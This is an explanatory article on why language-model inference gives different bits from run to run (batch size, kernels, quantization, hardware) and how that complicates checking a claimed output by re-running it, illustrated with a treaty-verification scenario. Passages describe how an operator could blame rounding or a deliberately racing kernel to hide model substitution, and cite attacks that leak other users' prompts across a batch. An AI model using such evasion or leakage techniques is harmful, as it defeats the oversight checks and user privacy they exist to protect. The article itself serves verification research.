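# Floating-point nondeterminism and the checking of AI inference by re-execution

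## Checking a model's output by running it again

Re-execution means repeating all or part of a reported computation to check whether the report is true. In artificial intelligence, it checks only whether a given text came from a given model and input. Customers of commercial AI services have reason to check this, since they pay for a named model but see only the text they receive. States and companies would have more reason if they let an AI system judge whether they keep their agreements with one another. Re-execution is difficult because language models compute with rounded numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds them. Two honest runs of the same model on the same input can therefore produce different texts.

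Suppose two rival states have promised to keep their biological laboratories free of weapons work, but neither will show the other its laboratory records. They agree on a language model, the exact question to ask it, and the form of its answer, which is a page of findings ending in YES for a violation or NO for none. The first state runs the model over its own records on its own computers and hands over a page ending in NO. The second state suspects that its rival ran a different model, perhaps a copy retrained to overlook certain experiments, and demands a repeat, as the agreement allows. Technicians load the agreed model, enter the same question and records, and get a page that matches the first for two sentences and then differs. Either the first state cheated, or it ran exactly what it claimed to run and the arithmetic came out slightly differently.

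The case is invented, but its parts come from published proposals. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argue that a capable model can serve as a trusted third party between people who do not trust each other. The parties agree on the model, the prompt and the permitted inputs and outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores private user data unsafely, so the model reads the company's code and database and may output only YES or NO. Among other conditions, users must be able to verify that the correct model ran with the correct prompt. President Trump announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." *How Would an AI Verification System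 Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, cautions that such a system cannot create a verification regime that the treaty's members have not agreed to, though it could improve how they collect and compare information.

The AI verifier is the model both states rely on to judge whether the agreement is being kept. The operator, here the first state, runs that model and reports its output. The checker, here the second state, tests the report by repeating the computation on a reference implementation, a trusted copy of the model and its software. Technical papers mostly call the operator a "provider" or "prover" and the checker a "verifier", which can be confusing when the model is also a verifier. Treaty proposals already include a checker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes partial re-runs of declared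 computations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a scheme in which a rival chooses which claimed computations to repeat. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* proposes doing the re-run in a sealed room that only a signed verdict may leave.

*IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing commercial model services, covers operators who serve a cheaper model under the claimed model's name or run the claimed model in a coarser number format than advertised. It assumes the operator wants to save computation or overcharge customers, so it leaves out operators willing to use extra computation to deceive the checker, as a state with a stake in the result might be. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues audited commercial services that offer the open Llama models and found that a third of them deviated from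 the reference weights. Some of these deviations may be routine updates, since *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers can also release a new version under an old model name without announcing it.

Running a model again can settle a suspicion about its output only if honest runs agree, and often they do not. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the experimenters set up the same model ten times on a GPU, the kind of parallel processor on which most language models run. After each set-up they ran one input three times and compared the second and third outputs with the first. Sixteen of these 20 repeats matched token for token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A checker who treated every mismatch as fraud would therefore have raised a false alarm in one repeat out of five. The paper attributes the variation to the order of floating-point operations on the GPU but does not identify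 the program responsible. Disagreement is more common when the equipment changes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises a study by Yuan and colleagues that varied the type and number of GPUs and the number of requests computed together. Across 12 configurations, reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

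The same problem affects methods that compare a service's answers with those of the claimed model in one reference configuration. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that under these methods, an honest provider that changes only how it deploys the model appears to have substituted another. Between rivals, the opposite problem matters at least as much, because a dishonest operator can blame rounding for a mismatch that has another cause. Cankaya describes this as plausible deniability.

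A cryptographic proof attached to each output would let the checker avoid re-running the model, but producing one takes a lot of computation. The times in one table of *Seal, Then Sample* add up to about 13.9 hours for a single inference, nearly all of it spent on an integer version of the computation that the proof can refer to, and the proof covers five of 163 chunks. Checking the proof took 46 seconds. Cankaya notes that zero-knowledge proofs for language models, which let the operator prove correctness without revealing the input, require determinism too.

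### Floating-point numbers

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, but a language model needs both very large and very small numbers. Floating-point formats handle this the way scientific notation does, by storing a few significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. With three significant decimal digits, 3450 becomes 3.45 × 10³ and 0.486 becomes 4.86 × 10⁻¹. When a result has more digits than the format can hold, the machine rounds it to the nearest number it can store.

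Real formats use binary digits. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the significant digits. A leading 1 is implied without being stored, so FP32 has 24 significant bits, or about seven decimal digits. BF16 uses 16 bits. It has the same eight exponent bits as FP32, so its range is about the same, up to roughly 3 × 10³⁸, but it has only eight significant bits, or between two and three decimal digits. In BF16, pi is 3.140625 and one third is 0.333984375. BF16 can't represent every whole number above 256, and the next number after 256 is 258. Google's AI researchers developed the format to save memory and time in machine learning, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes it as common for models on commercial GPUs.

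Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. The exact answer is 1012.

- From left to right: 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000. The second four disappears the same way, and so does the third. The total is 1000.
- Fours first: 4 + 4 is 8, and 8 + 4 is 12, both of which fit. Then 1000 + 12 is 1012, which rounds to 1010.

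The machine rounded every step correctly both times. The second total is closer to the exact sum, but a checker who got 1010 could not infer that an operator reporting 1000 had added different numbers. In BF16, 256 + 1 + 1 also depends on the order, giving 256 from left to right and 258 if the ones are added first.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). Although a + b still equals b + a, grouping three or more numbers differently changes which intermediate totals the machine has to round. Longer sums give more chances for the result to change. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a short program that adds four values between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the program got 102 different answers, all close to zero, using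 a 64-bit format with about sixteen decimal digits. Programmers have long known about this behaviour. In *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Goldberg complained that many people thought the subject esoteric although nearly every computer depends on it.

### One forward pass

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. A forward pass runs these vectors through the model once. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vectors pass through a stack of blocks that have the same structure but different weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that Cankaya reproduced bit for bit in software, has 36 blocks. Each block contains an attention step and a feed-forward step, with a normalisation before each. The vector that a layer computes for a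 token is the token's activation at that layer. After the last block, the model normalises the final activation and multiplies it by a matrix to produce logits, the scores it gives each possible next token.

Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. To produce one output number, the GPU multiplies each entry of a vector by a matching weight and adds up the products. If the vector has 4,096 entries, each output number is a sum of 4,096 terms. According to Cankaya, the GPU keeps the running total in FP32 and rounds the final total to BF16 when it writes it to memory. Two totals that differ only in their last FP32 digits will usually round to the same BF16 number. Occasionally they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and a difference in the seventh digit becomes a difference in the third.

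Normalisation keeps activations from growing or shrinking out of range. In the common variant, RMSNorm, the GPU squares all entries of a vector and averages the squares. It then divides each entry by the square root of that average and multiplies the result by a weight. The average again requires a sum over the whole vector.

Attention is the step in which tokens take in information from one another. Matrix multiplications turn each token's activation into three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The GPU scores every token up to and including the current one by multiplying the entries of that token's key by those of the current token's query and adding the products. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The current token's result is the sum of these tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. Attention therefore adds along both the length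 of the vectors and the length of the text. In a document of 10,000 tokens, the last token's result is a sum of 10,000 terms.

According to Thinking Machines, matrix multiplication, normalisation and attention are the only operations in a forward pass that add many numbers into one. Such an operation is called a reduction, and the order in which it adds its terms is the reduction order. The remaining steps handle each number by itself or combine two numbers at a time, so they have no order to vary. Their results can still differ between types of processor, because chips approximate functions such as the exponential and the square root differently.

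In the last step, the software converts the logits into probabilities and chooses a token. At temperature zero it takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures it draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. This draw is the easiest part of the process to repeat, because software uses a pseudorandom generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, the seed. Baker and colleagues, who list six obstacles to replaying a model's computation exactly, deal with this one by having the operator record and share the seeds. The record should also include sampling settings such as the temperature. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for verifiable AI services, sets the goal that every honest re-run with the same model, hardware architecture, prompt, seed and decoding settings should return the identical output. Ordinary systems don't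 meet this goal because of rounding.

### Prefill, decode and batches

The model generates one token at a time, with a forward pass for each. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the server stores them in a KV cache (for "key" and "value") and computes new ones only for the newest token.

Inference with a cache has two phases. During prefill, the server processes many prompt tokens in each pass and fills the cache. During decode, it produces new tokens one at a time and reads the cache for the earlier ones. Cankaya cites usage data from late 2025 in which the average request had a prompt of about 5,400 tokens and a response of about 600. For such a request, prefill can be a single pass with about 5,400 rows in its matrices, while decode takes about 600 passes with one row each.

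Computing one row at a time leaves most of a GPU idle, so servers process the requests of several users together in a batch. A batch of 64 average requests would have prefill matrices with 345,600 rows and decode matrices with 64. Under continuous batching, the batch keeps changing as requests join when they arrive and leave when they finish, and a server may split a long prompt into chunks to fit them between other work. *Vosti* (2026), a system for deterministic inference, starts from the principle that these choices "should change performance, not model results." In exact arithmetic the principle would hold automatically, because no user's numbers enter another user's sums.

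The result of a floating-point sum can depend on which kernel computes it. A kernel is a program that a GPU runs for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and it determines how the GPU's cores divide the work. To add 100 numbers, a kernel can have one core add them in order, or have five cores add twenty each and then add the five subtotals. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, a kernel that adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4 in order returns 1000, and one that adds the fours on a separate core returns 1010. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same operation and select one largely by the shape of the matrices, so the batch size can affect the reduction order, which is the order in which the numbers are added.

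A checker will rarely match the operator's tensor shapes by chance. The operator generated the reported text in decode, one token at a time, alongside whatever other requests were on the server at that moment. The checker already has the complete text and can process it alone in one prefill pass, perhaps on a different GPU. Both compute the same mathematical function of the same weights and tokens, but in the case of the two states, these differences alone could make the page of findings diverge after two sentences.

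### Exact agreement or an agreed margin

Two remedies can make a mismatch informative again. The first is to make honest runs bit-exact, meaning that they agree in every bit. Either the software always adds in the same order, or the operator records whatever determines the order and the checker copies it. The two parties can then simply compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file that change if even one bit changes. *EigenAI* insists on this remedy, arguing that with even one bit of drift a checker could not tell honest disagreement from dishonesty. The operator has to run slower kernels or keep fuller records, and the checker needs matching hardware or a faithful emulation of it.

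The second remedy is to allow for differences between honest runs. The checker measures how much runs known to be honest differ, sets a tolerance, and accuses the operator only when a result falls outside it. This places fewer demands on the equipment, but someone has to choose a tolerance wide enough to avoid accusing honest operators and narrow enough to catch a substituted model. The operator also knows that any result within the tolerance will pass.

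## Why the same request gives different bits

Whether a check requires identical bits or allows an agreed tolerance, its designer first has to know why two honest runs add numbers in a different order. People often use "nondeterminism" for two different causes. In true nondeterminism, the same program with the same complete input on the same machine can give different bits each time, because parallel threads race to add their numbers into one memory cell. In non-invariance, every run is repeatable, but the order of addition depends on something the user doesn't see, such as how many other requests the server was handling.

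A user cannot tell whether a hidden circumstance or a race caused the difference, since in both cases the same question gets different answers. The operator can record a hidden circumstance, which lets the checker reproduce the result exactly, but if the cause is a race, even the operator cannot reproduce its own result on demand.

### Atomic adds

A GPU has many cores that work at the same time. NVIDIA's A100 data-centre GPU has 108, and its successor, the H100, has 132. Suppose 100 cores each hold one number and the program needs the total. If they all add to the same memory cell with ordinary reads and writes, two cores might read the same old total, and whichever wrote last would erase the other's contribution. An atomic add prevents this by combining the read, the addition and the write into a single step that no other core can interrupt. Every number is then added to the total, but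 in whatever order the cores finish.

On a machine that keeps three significant digits, four cores holding 1000, 4, 4 and 4 can produce two different totals, depending on the order in which their values are added. If the 1000 arrives first or second, each 4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1000. If it arrives third or last, at least two of the 4s have already been added together, and the total rounds to 1010.

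The order of arrival is practically random, and no operator records the conditions that affect it. GPU threads run in groups called warps, and a scheduler on the chip keeps choosing among the warps that are ready to continue. According to Cankaya, which warps are ready depends on which ones are waiting for memory, what the caches contain, the clock speed, the chip's temperature and the order in which the memory controller serves requests.

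Programmers accept the randomness of atomic adds because they are fast. *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* describes a summation routine with three settings. The fastest uses atomic adds and finishes in a single kernel, but its results may vary slightly from run to run. The default is slightly slower but gives the same bits every time on the same GPU. It adds in a fixed tree, first within each thread, then across the threads in a warp, then across the warps in a block, and a second kernel adds the block totals. The strictest setting also gives the same bits on different GPUs, but takes 20 to 30 per cent longer on large sums.

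### The "concurrency plus floating point" explanation

Many people attribute the variation in language models' answers to races. A GPU runs thousands of threads that finish in an unpredictable order, and the result of floating-point addition depends on order, so the answers vary. Thinking Machines call this the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis and quote several versions of it, including one from a research preprint. The hypothesis is correct for some GPU programs. AMD's *Bitwise reproducibility*, a documentation page for a sparse-matrix library, warns that the results of some of the library's routines vary from run to run, typically where the routines use atomics.

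Thinking Machines tested the hypothesis that concurrency and rounding together are enough to cause variation. They used matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in a language model. They multiplied two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices of random BF16 numbers on a GPU and repeated the multiplication 1,000 times. Every product matched a reference product bit for bit. The test involved plenty of concurrency and rounding, so some of the products should have differed if the hypothesis were true.

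A further test changed only the number of rows. The program multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix and kept the first row of the result. It then multiplied only the first row of the first matrix by the same second matrix. The two answers would be equal in exact arithmetic, but on the GPU they differed by as much as 1,669.25. The gap is larger than usual because the inputs run from −1000 to 1000, so products of up to a million largely cancel, leaving rounding errors that are large relative to the result. A race would make the gap vary between runs, but it is the same every time.

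Thinking Machines conclude that an inference server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests always gives the same results. But a single user supplies only one of those requests. The others determine the batch size, which affects the rounding. The load on a public server changes constantly, so it acts as a random input to each user's results. The same problem arises on CPUs and on Google's TPU chips, where the software also adapts to the batch size.

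*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), which uses language models to write GPU kernels, agrees that atomic adds are uncommon in modern inference and treats changes in the batch as the main problem. Most kernels can avoid atomics because there is usually enough separate work for every core. To sum each of 500 vectors, for example, a kernel can give each core a whole vector, so no two cores add to the same total. The order of addition matters only when there are fewer vectors than cores.

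### Split reductions

When a kernel has too few rows to occupy the GPU, it can divide each sum among several cores, which is called a split reduction. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers and two cores. If the row is alone in its batch, one core adds the first two numbers, the other adds the last two, and the kernel adds the two subtotals. If the batch has four rows, there is enough work without splitting, so each core takes complete rows and adds each row's four numbers from left to right.

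On the three-digit machine, the split changes the total of the row 1000, 4, 4, 4 from 1000 to 1010. Requests from three other users have changed this row's result, although none of their numbers entered its sum.

In a matrix multiplication, the split runs along the dimension programmers call K. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix gives M × N numbers, each a sum of K products. The model's design fixes K and N, but M is the number of tokens in the pass, so it changes with the batch. A kernel might proceed as follows.

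1. It cuts the output into rectangular tiles and assigns one tile to each core. Each core adds all K products for every number in its tile, so the cores don't need to exchange anything.
2. The library compares the number of tiles with the number of cores. An output of 1,024 × 1,024 with tiles of 128 × 128 has only 64 tiles, which would leave more than half of an H100's 132 cores idle.
3. To occupy more cores, the library gives each tile to two of them. One adds the first half of the K products and the other adds the second half, which makes 128 pieces of work.
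4. The kernel adds the two subtotals for each output number and writes the result.

Step 3 is the split-K strategy. The shape of the output, and therefore the batch, affects whether the library uses this strategy and how many parts it divides K into. The tile size can also change with the batch. A kernel that works on tiles 256 rows high would waste most of its computation on a batch of 32, so a library may switch to a smaller tile. At a batch size of one, the fastest kernels often use different circuits on the chip.

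Attention has an equivalent called split-KV, which divides the list of earlier tokens. With 1,000 earlier tokens and four parts, each core adds 250 terms. Decode often requires this because each request contributes only one new token, so with a long text one core would otherwise do all the adding while the rest wait. Thinking Machines describe a widely used scheduling method that picks the largest part size that still keeps every core busy, so the division depends on how much other work there is.

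The KV cache can also change the order of additions. Suppose a kernel adds in blocks of 32 tokens, and a request has 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. A kernel that handles the cached and new tokens separately needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second, with some partly empty. A kernel that handles all 128 tokens together needs four full blocks. The subtotals differ, so the last digits of the result may differ too. A checker who replays a decoded text in one prefill pass can change the order in the same way.

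Other choices in the server software have the same effect. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so a pass has several rows per request instead of the one row in ordinary decoding. A server that runs short of memory may discard part of a cache and recompute it later in a different batch. *Vosti* concludes that fixing the kernels is not enough if the server software feeds them different inputs.

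A request's position in the batch usually doesn't affect its result. Zhao and colleagues call a kernel position-invariant if a row gets the same result in any position within a batch of fixed shape. In the software they examined, the standard kernels for matrix multiplication and RMSNorm were position-invariant but not batch-invariant. Attention with split-KV was neither. Thinking Machines mention another exception, the matrix multiplication method stream-K, which divides K differently for different output tiles to balance the load.

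### Cankaya's controlled tests

The matrix tests by Thinking Machines cover single operations. Cankaya tested complete models on rented NVIDIA GPUs, using unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two common programs for running language models. He did not turn on any of the settings that make the software deterministic but slower. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. For decode he used forced replay, which feeds the same tokens to both runs, so any difference came from the arithmetic and not from different text.

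He compared log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens) and, where the software allowed, key vectors and activations. He used the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. It is zero only if every number matches.

Four things had to stay fixed for repeated runs to match: the GPU product; the software, including the versions of NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit and the inference program; the number format of the weights and the kernel that reads it; and the number of GPUs sharing each matrix multiplication. With these and the batch unchanged, the distance between runs was exactly zero in both prefill and decode, except for some integer-quantized models. In one series he ran the same prompt ten times on each of seven GPU products, at batch sizes of one, two and four, and found no variation within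 any product. Two A100s from different hosting companies, with different connections to their host machines, also gave identical results, so small manufacturing differences between chips don't explain the mismatches that users see.

Cankaya then added other requests to the batch while keeping the first one the same. This generally changed the first request's results, but the pattern depended on the phase and the length of the text.

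In prefill, the differences shrank as the prompts got longer, and they disappeared first at the larger batch sizes. Above about 4,000 tokens, batch size had no effect. Cankaya's explanation is that once one prompt supplies thousands of rows to the prefill matrices, adding requests to the batch no longer makes the library switch to a different kernel.

Decode matrices stay small, so their best kernel keeps changing with the batch size. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, still gave identical results, probably because they used the same kernel and order of addition. These groups of sizes were the same across prompts for a given text length. They became rarer as the text grew, which Cankaya links to the growing list of earlier tokens that attention has to divide.

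In these experiments, the number of neighbouring requests changed the bits, but their content never did. A checker would therefore need one extra integer for each forward pass, the batch size, if the server runs prefill and decode in separate passes. If the server mixes them in one pass, the operator must also record each request's phase and length, because these determine the shapes of the matrices.

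### An exception in integer-quantized models

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, often as four-bit or eight-bit integers with a scale factor that converts them back during multiplication. Cankaya tested models from several families in BF16, eight-bit floating point and integer formats. Some of the integer models gave different results from run to run even with every condition fixed.

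Cankaya isolated the cause in Qwen 3 8B, a model with about eight billion weights. Repeated runs matched for a version quantized with the AWQ method. They also matched for a version quantized with the GPTQ method, as long as vLLM used a kernel called marlin. When he switched marlin off, vLLM fell back on a kernel called exllama, and repeated runs diverged in both prefill and decode. The exllama source code adds partial results into the output with atomic adds. He also traced varying results in a larger model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, to the conversion of its four-bit weights.

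A language model's forward pass is deterministic from run to run only with particular kernels, so a checker has to know which ones the operator used. Thinking Machines argue that the forward pass is deterministic because none of its operations require atomic adds. That premise fits Cankaya's results, since marlin does the same job as exllama without racing, but a kernel can use atomic adds that it doesn't need. Rival states could forbid racing kernels in their agreement. Otherwise, an operator could choose one on purpose and blame it for any mismatch.

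Repeated runs on one machine can also differ without a race. The mismatches in the *Seal, Then Sample* experiment could have come from an atomic add or from caching. If the server kept part of the first run in its cache, the repeat would compute fewer rows and might use a different kernel. Distinguishing these explanations would require a record of what each pass computed, or a repeat with the cache cleared.

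### When other users' data matter

Cankaya's result on neighbouring requests does not hold for every design. Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception. In these models, the feed-forward step of a block consists of many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) points out that the router treats each token independently, but the number of tokens that reach an expert depends on the whole batch.

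Suppose eight requests are in decode and the router sends the operator's token to expert 5. Depending on what the other seven users are writing about, expert 5 may receive one token or six. The batch size is eight either way, but the expert's matrix has one row in the first case and six in the second, and the library may use a different kernel. *RaMP* (2026), a study of how to make these kernels faster, found that in one batch of 256 tokens spread over eight GPUs, the fastest tile height ranged from 6 to 32 rows, depending on how many tokens each GPU received. *RaMP* measured speed and not bits, so an effect on rounding is only an inference. Cankaya tested several mixture-of-experts models and reports that repeated runs matched, but they would match whether or not the other requests' data affected the result. If it does, recording the batch size is not enough, and the operator would have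 to keep the whole batch, an option that Cankaya also lists.

The dependence is stronger if experts have limited capacity. Under expert-choice routing, which the survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, each expert picks a fixed number of tokens to process. Say an expert can take two tokens and the operator's token has the second-highest score. If another user's token with a higher score joins the pool, it pushes the operator's token out, and a different set of experts processes the operator's token. This would happen even with perfect arithmetic, because the function the model computes now takes other users' data as input. *Leak Your Data Across the Batch* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) cites two attacks from 2024 that exploit such dependence. One recovered another user's prompt from the way the router handled ties. The other filled the experts'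 buffers to degrade or steer other users' outputs. The Qwen3 router that Cankaya inspected takes the top-scoring experts for each token, and the steps he lists include no capacity limit.

Foerster and colleagues study a different cause, the quantization of activations. Weights stay the same after training, so a developer can choose their scale in advance. Activations change with every input, so dynamic quantization computes their scale while the model runs. For eight-bit integers, the software subtracts the smallest activation from the largest and divides by 255 to get the scale. It then divides each activation by the scale, rounds to a whole number, and adds an offset so that the smallest value becomes zero.

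If the software sets the rounding scale from the largest and smallest values in the whole batch, one user's activations can change the rounding for everyone. Suppose a request's activations run from −2 to 3. Processed alone, it gets a scale of 5/255, or about 0.0196, and an activation of 0.49 is rounded to 0.490. If another request with a largest activation of 49 joins the batch, the scale becomes 51/255, or 0.2, and the same activation is rounded to 0.4. This error is far larger than those from reordering a sum, and a checker who knows only the batch size cannot reproduce it. In experiments with batches of two, Foerster and colleagues used this effect to recover the other user's tokens with at least 99.6 per cent accuracy.

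Software can avoid this by computing a separate scale for each token, as programs that serve language models usually do for eight-bit integers. But Foerster and colleagues found that vLLM computed one scale over the whole batch by default when it converted a model to eight-bit floating point at launch. SGLang, a similar program, offered this as an option. ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, which run many kinds of model, did it by default in their dynamic quantization tools. Cankaya also tested eight-bit floating-point models, but his finding conflicts with theirs only if his models used one scale for the whole batch.

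### The same effect in image models

Most measurements of batch effects concern text. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for them in six text-to-image models, using three types of GPU and four number formats. They fixed the prompt and random seed, then compared the image generated alone with the one generated in a batch, usually of eight. They also repeated each kind of run under identical conditions.

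Exact repeats matched bit for bit, including repeats of whole batches, but batching changed nearly every image. HiDream-O1 was the exception, giving identical images at every tested batch size in BF16 and eight-bit integers, though not in eight-bit floating point. The size of the change varied widely between models. Conde and colleagues measured it with structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and lower for images that differ more. FLUX 3 Klein stayed at about 0.999 in BF16, while Janus-Pro-7B, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens much as a language model generates text, averaged 0.229 with greedy decoding. Most batched images were different but equally good, although one model drew a scoreboard correctly when the request ran alone and got digits wrong when it ran in a batch.

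A separate test of Janus-Pro-7B placed four target prompts in batches with two different sets of companions and at three positions. Each target's image was identical in all of these batches but differed from the image generated alone. As in Cankaya's experiments, the output depended on the size of the batch but not on its contents. One set of runs with another model, SDXL, fits this pattern less well, because 197 of 3,150 pairs of images made from the same prompt in batches of eight did not match.

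Conde and colleagues also looked for the first operation whose result changed. In Janus-Pro-7B it was an RMSNorm in layer 11. When they ran that operation by itself on an H100 with 62 token positions, the results for a batch of one and a batch of eight differed at only one position, where 11 of the 8,192 numbers differed by at most about 0.001. In Qwen-Image, running in eight-bit floating point, the first change came from a quantization scale shared across the batch. Fixing the scale reduced the difference but did not remove it. They think batch-dependent kernels explain the overall pattern, but they present this as a hypothesis because they did not instrument all the kernels.

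### Hardware, libraries and parallelism

The batch is the hidden factor that changes from second to second. Others stay the same while an operator keeps the same equipment, but often differ between an operator and a checker. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025), which presents a method for checking inference, lists the GPU type, the CUDA version, the attention implementation, the division of matrices among GPUs, and algebraic rewrites of the calculation.

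**Type of GPU.** The circuits that multiply matrices add numbers in an order that differs between chip generations, and no software setting changes that order. Cankaya compared the activations of seven GPU products on the same prompt. Three from the Hopper generation (two versions of the H100 and the H200) gave identical activations. The distance between their activations and those of an A100 was 0.526.

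**Library version.** A new version of a library may choose a different kernel for the same matrix. The manual for cuBLAS, NVIDIA's main library for matrix multiplication, guarantees the same bits at every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores, but not across toolkit versions (quoted in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*). On A100s, Cankaya found identical activations with CUDA 12.8 and 12.9, but changes of 1 to 5 per cent between 11.8 and 12.1, which he attributes to changes in the list of available kernels.

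Several attention implementations compute the same formula but divide the text into different blocks and combine the partial results differently. An operator can switch between them with a setting, without changing the model.

**Tensor parallelism.** Large models don't fit on one GPU, so servers often split each matrix among several GPUs, which then combine their partial sums. In a common method, the ring all-reduce, each GPU adds its part and passes the subtotal to the next. To keep all the connections busy, different segments of the result start at different GPUs, so one segment may be added in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and the next in the order 2, 3, 4, 1. Using a different number of GPUs changes the sums again. Pipeline parallelism, which puts whole layers on different GPUs, only copies activations from one GPU to the next. Cankaya ran a model this way on one, two and four A100s, and the outputs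 did not change.

**Algebraic rewrites.** A compiler may replace a formula with one that is mathematically equal but faster, such as multiplying by a reciprocal instead of dividing. With three significant digits, 2 ÷ 3 is 0.667, but 2 × 0.333 is 0.666.

Cankaya roughly ranks the causes by the size of their effect. Number format and quantization have the largest effect, followed by the attention implementation and then the type of GPU. Batch size, tensor parallelism and the choice between prefill and decode come last. He also found that the effects roughly add up, so removing one cause shrinks the total difference without eliminating it.

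In some of his measurements, he ran a model on an A100, repeated the computation on an H100, and divided the effect of a changed setting by the effect of changing the GPU alone. A ratio near one means that the effect of the setting can't be distinguished from that of the hardware.

| Changed setting | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Four-bit quantization method (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention implementation | 10.5 | 5.0 |
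| Batch size (nine sizes from 1 to 17) | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Tensor parallelism (1, 2 or 4 GPUs) | 0.90 | not measured |

These figures come from two language models with seven and eight billion weights, and the order may not hold elsewhere. In the image experiments, moving Janus-Pro-7B to another type of GPU changed its images about as much as batching did, while for Qwen-Image batching had the larger effect. The marlin row is the most awkward for a checker with different hardware, because switching that kernel off introduced a race condition into a repeatable computation, yet the resulting difference was no larger than that from changing the GPU.

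## How a rounding difference changes the answer

Rounding differences first appear in the activations, which aren't visible in the output text. They change the answer only if they persist to the last step and alter which token the software picks, and most don't.

### From a layer to the logits

Suppose the operator and the checker add the same products in a different order in one early layer, so their FP32 totals differ slightly. Each then rounds its total to 16 bits for the next kernel, and the small difference either vanishes or becomes a full BF16 step. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in standard kernels on an A100. In nearly all of them, with the exception of attention, the error came from this rounding and the arithmetic contributed very little.

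A difference that survives enters every sum in the next layer. Zhu and colleagues divide the error in a layer's output into three parts: the rounding that the layer adds, the error it inherits from the layer below, and the error in the keys and values of earlier tokens. In five models, they compared low-precision runs with an FP32 run on an H100 and found that the total error grew roughly exponentially with depth. But *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) describes an "avalanche effect" in the early layers, where a small disturbance either grows rapidly or dies out.

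### Two logits one step apart

BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so a logit can be 12.4375 or 12.5 but nothing in between. The rounding boundary between them is 12.46875.

Suppose the two leading candidates for the next word in the first state's page of findings are "routine" and "unusual". The table shows the operator's run and two results an honest checker might get.

| Run | "routine", before rounding | "routine", stored | "unusual", before rounding | "unusual", stored | Result |
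|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 12.475 | 12.5 | 12.460 | 12.4375 | "routine" |
| Checker, case A | 12.465 | 12.4375 | 12.460 | 12.4375 | tie |
| Checker, case B | 12.465 | 12.4375 | 12.470 | 12.5 | "unusual" |

No logit moved by more than 0.01 before rounding. In case A, "routine" is still slightly ahead, but rounding makes the two logits equal. Software breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, which may select "unusual". In case B, "unusual" is now ahead.

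*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rival token overtakes the leader if the change in its logit minus the change in the leader's exceeds the leader's original lead. In case B, the rival's stored logit rose by 0.0625 and the leader's fell by 0.0625, a difference of 0.125, which is twice the original lead.

To see what decides whether a token flips, Du and colleagues ran a model with 1.1 billion weights on 100 school maths problems, once in BF16 and once in FP16, on the same GPU. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 has eleven significant bits and a much narrower range. The two runs produced different texts for 59 of the 100 problems. The error in the late activations was about the same whether or not the texts diverged, but the leading token's median margin was about 5.9 logits in the texts that agreed and close to zero at the points where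 the others split. In 30 of the 59 splits, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16. The flip condition holds for any two sets of logits, but the figure of 59 per cent does not carry over to a checker who uses the operator's format, because changing the format disturbs the numbers in a different way from changing the batch.

Zhu and colleagues found that answers to medical exam questions began to flip much more often once the error in the final activation passed a threshold. This result is compatible with that of Du and colleagues, despite seeming to disagree, because Du and colleagues compared runs with similar amounts of error, so the lead decided the outcome, while Zhu and colleagues looked across a wide range of errors.

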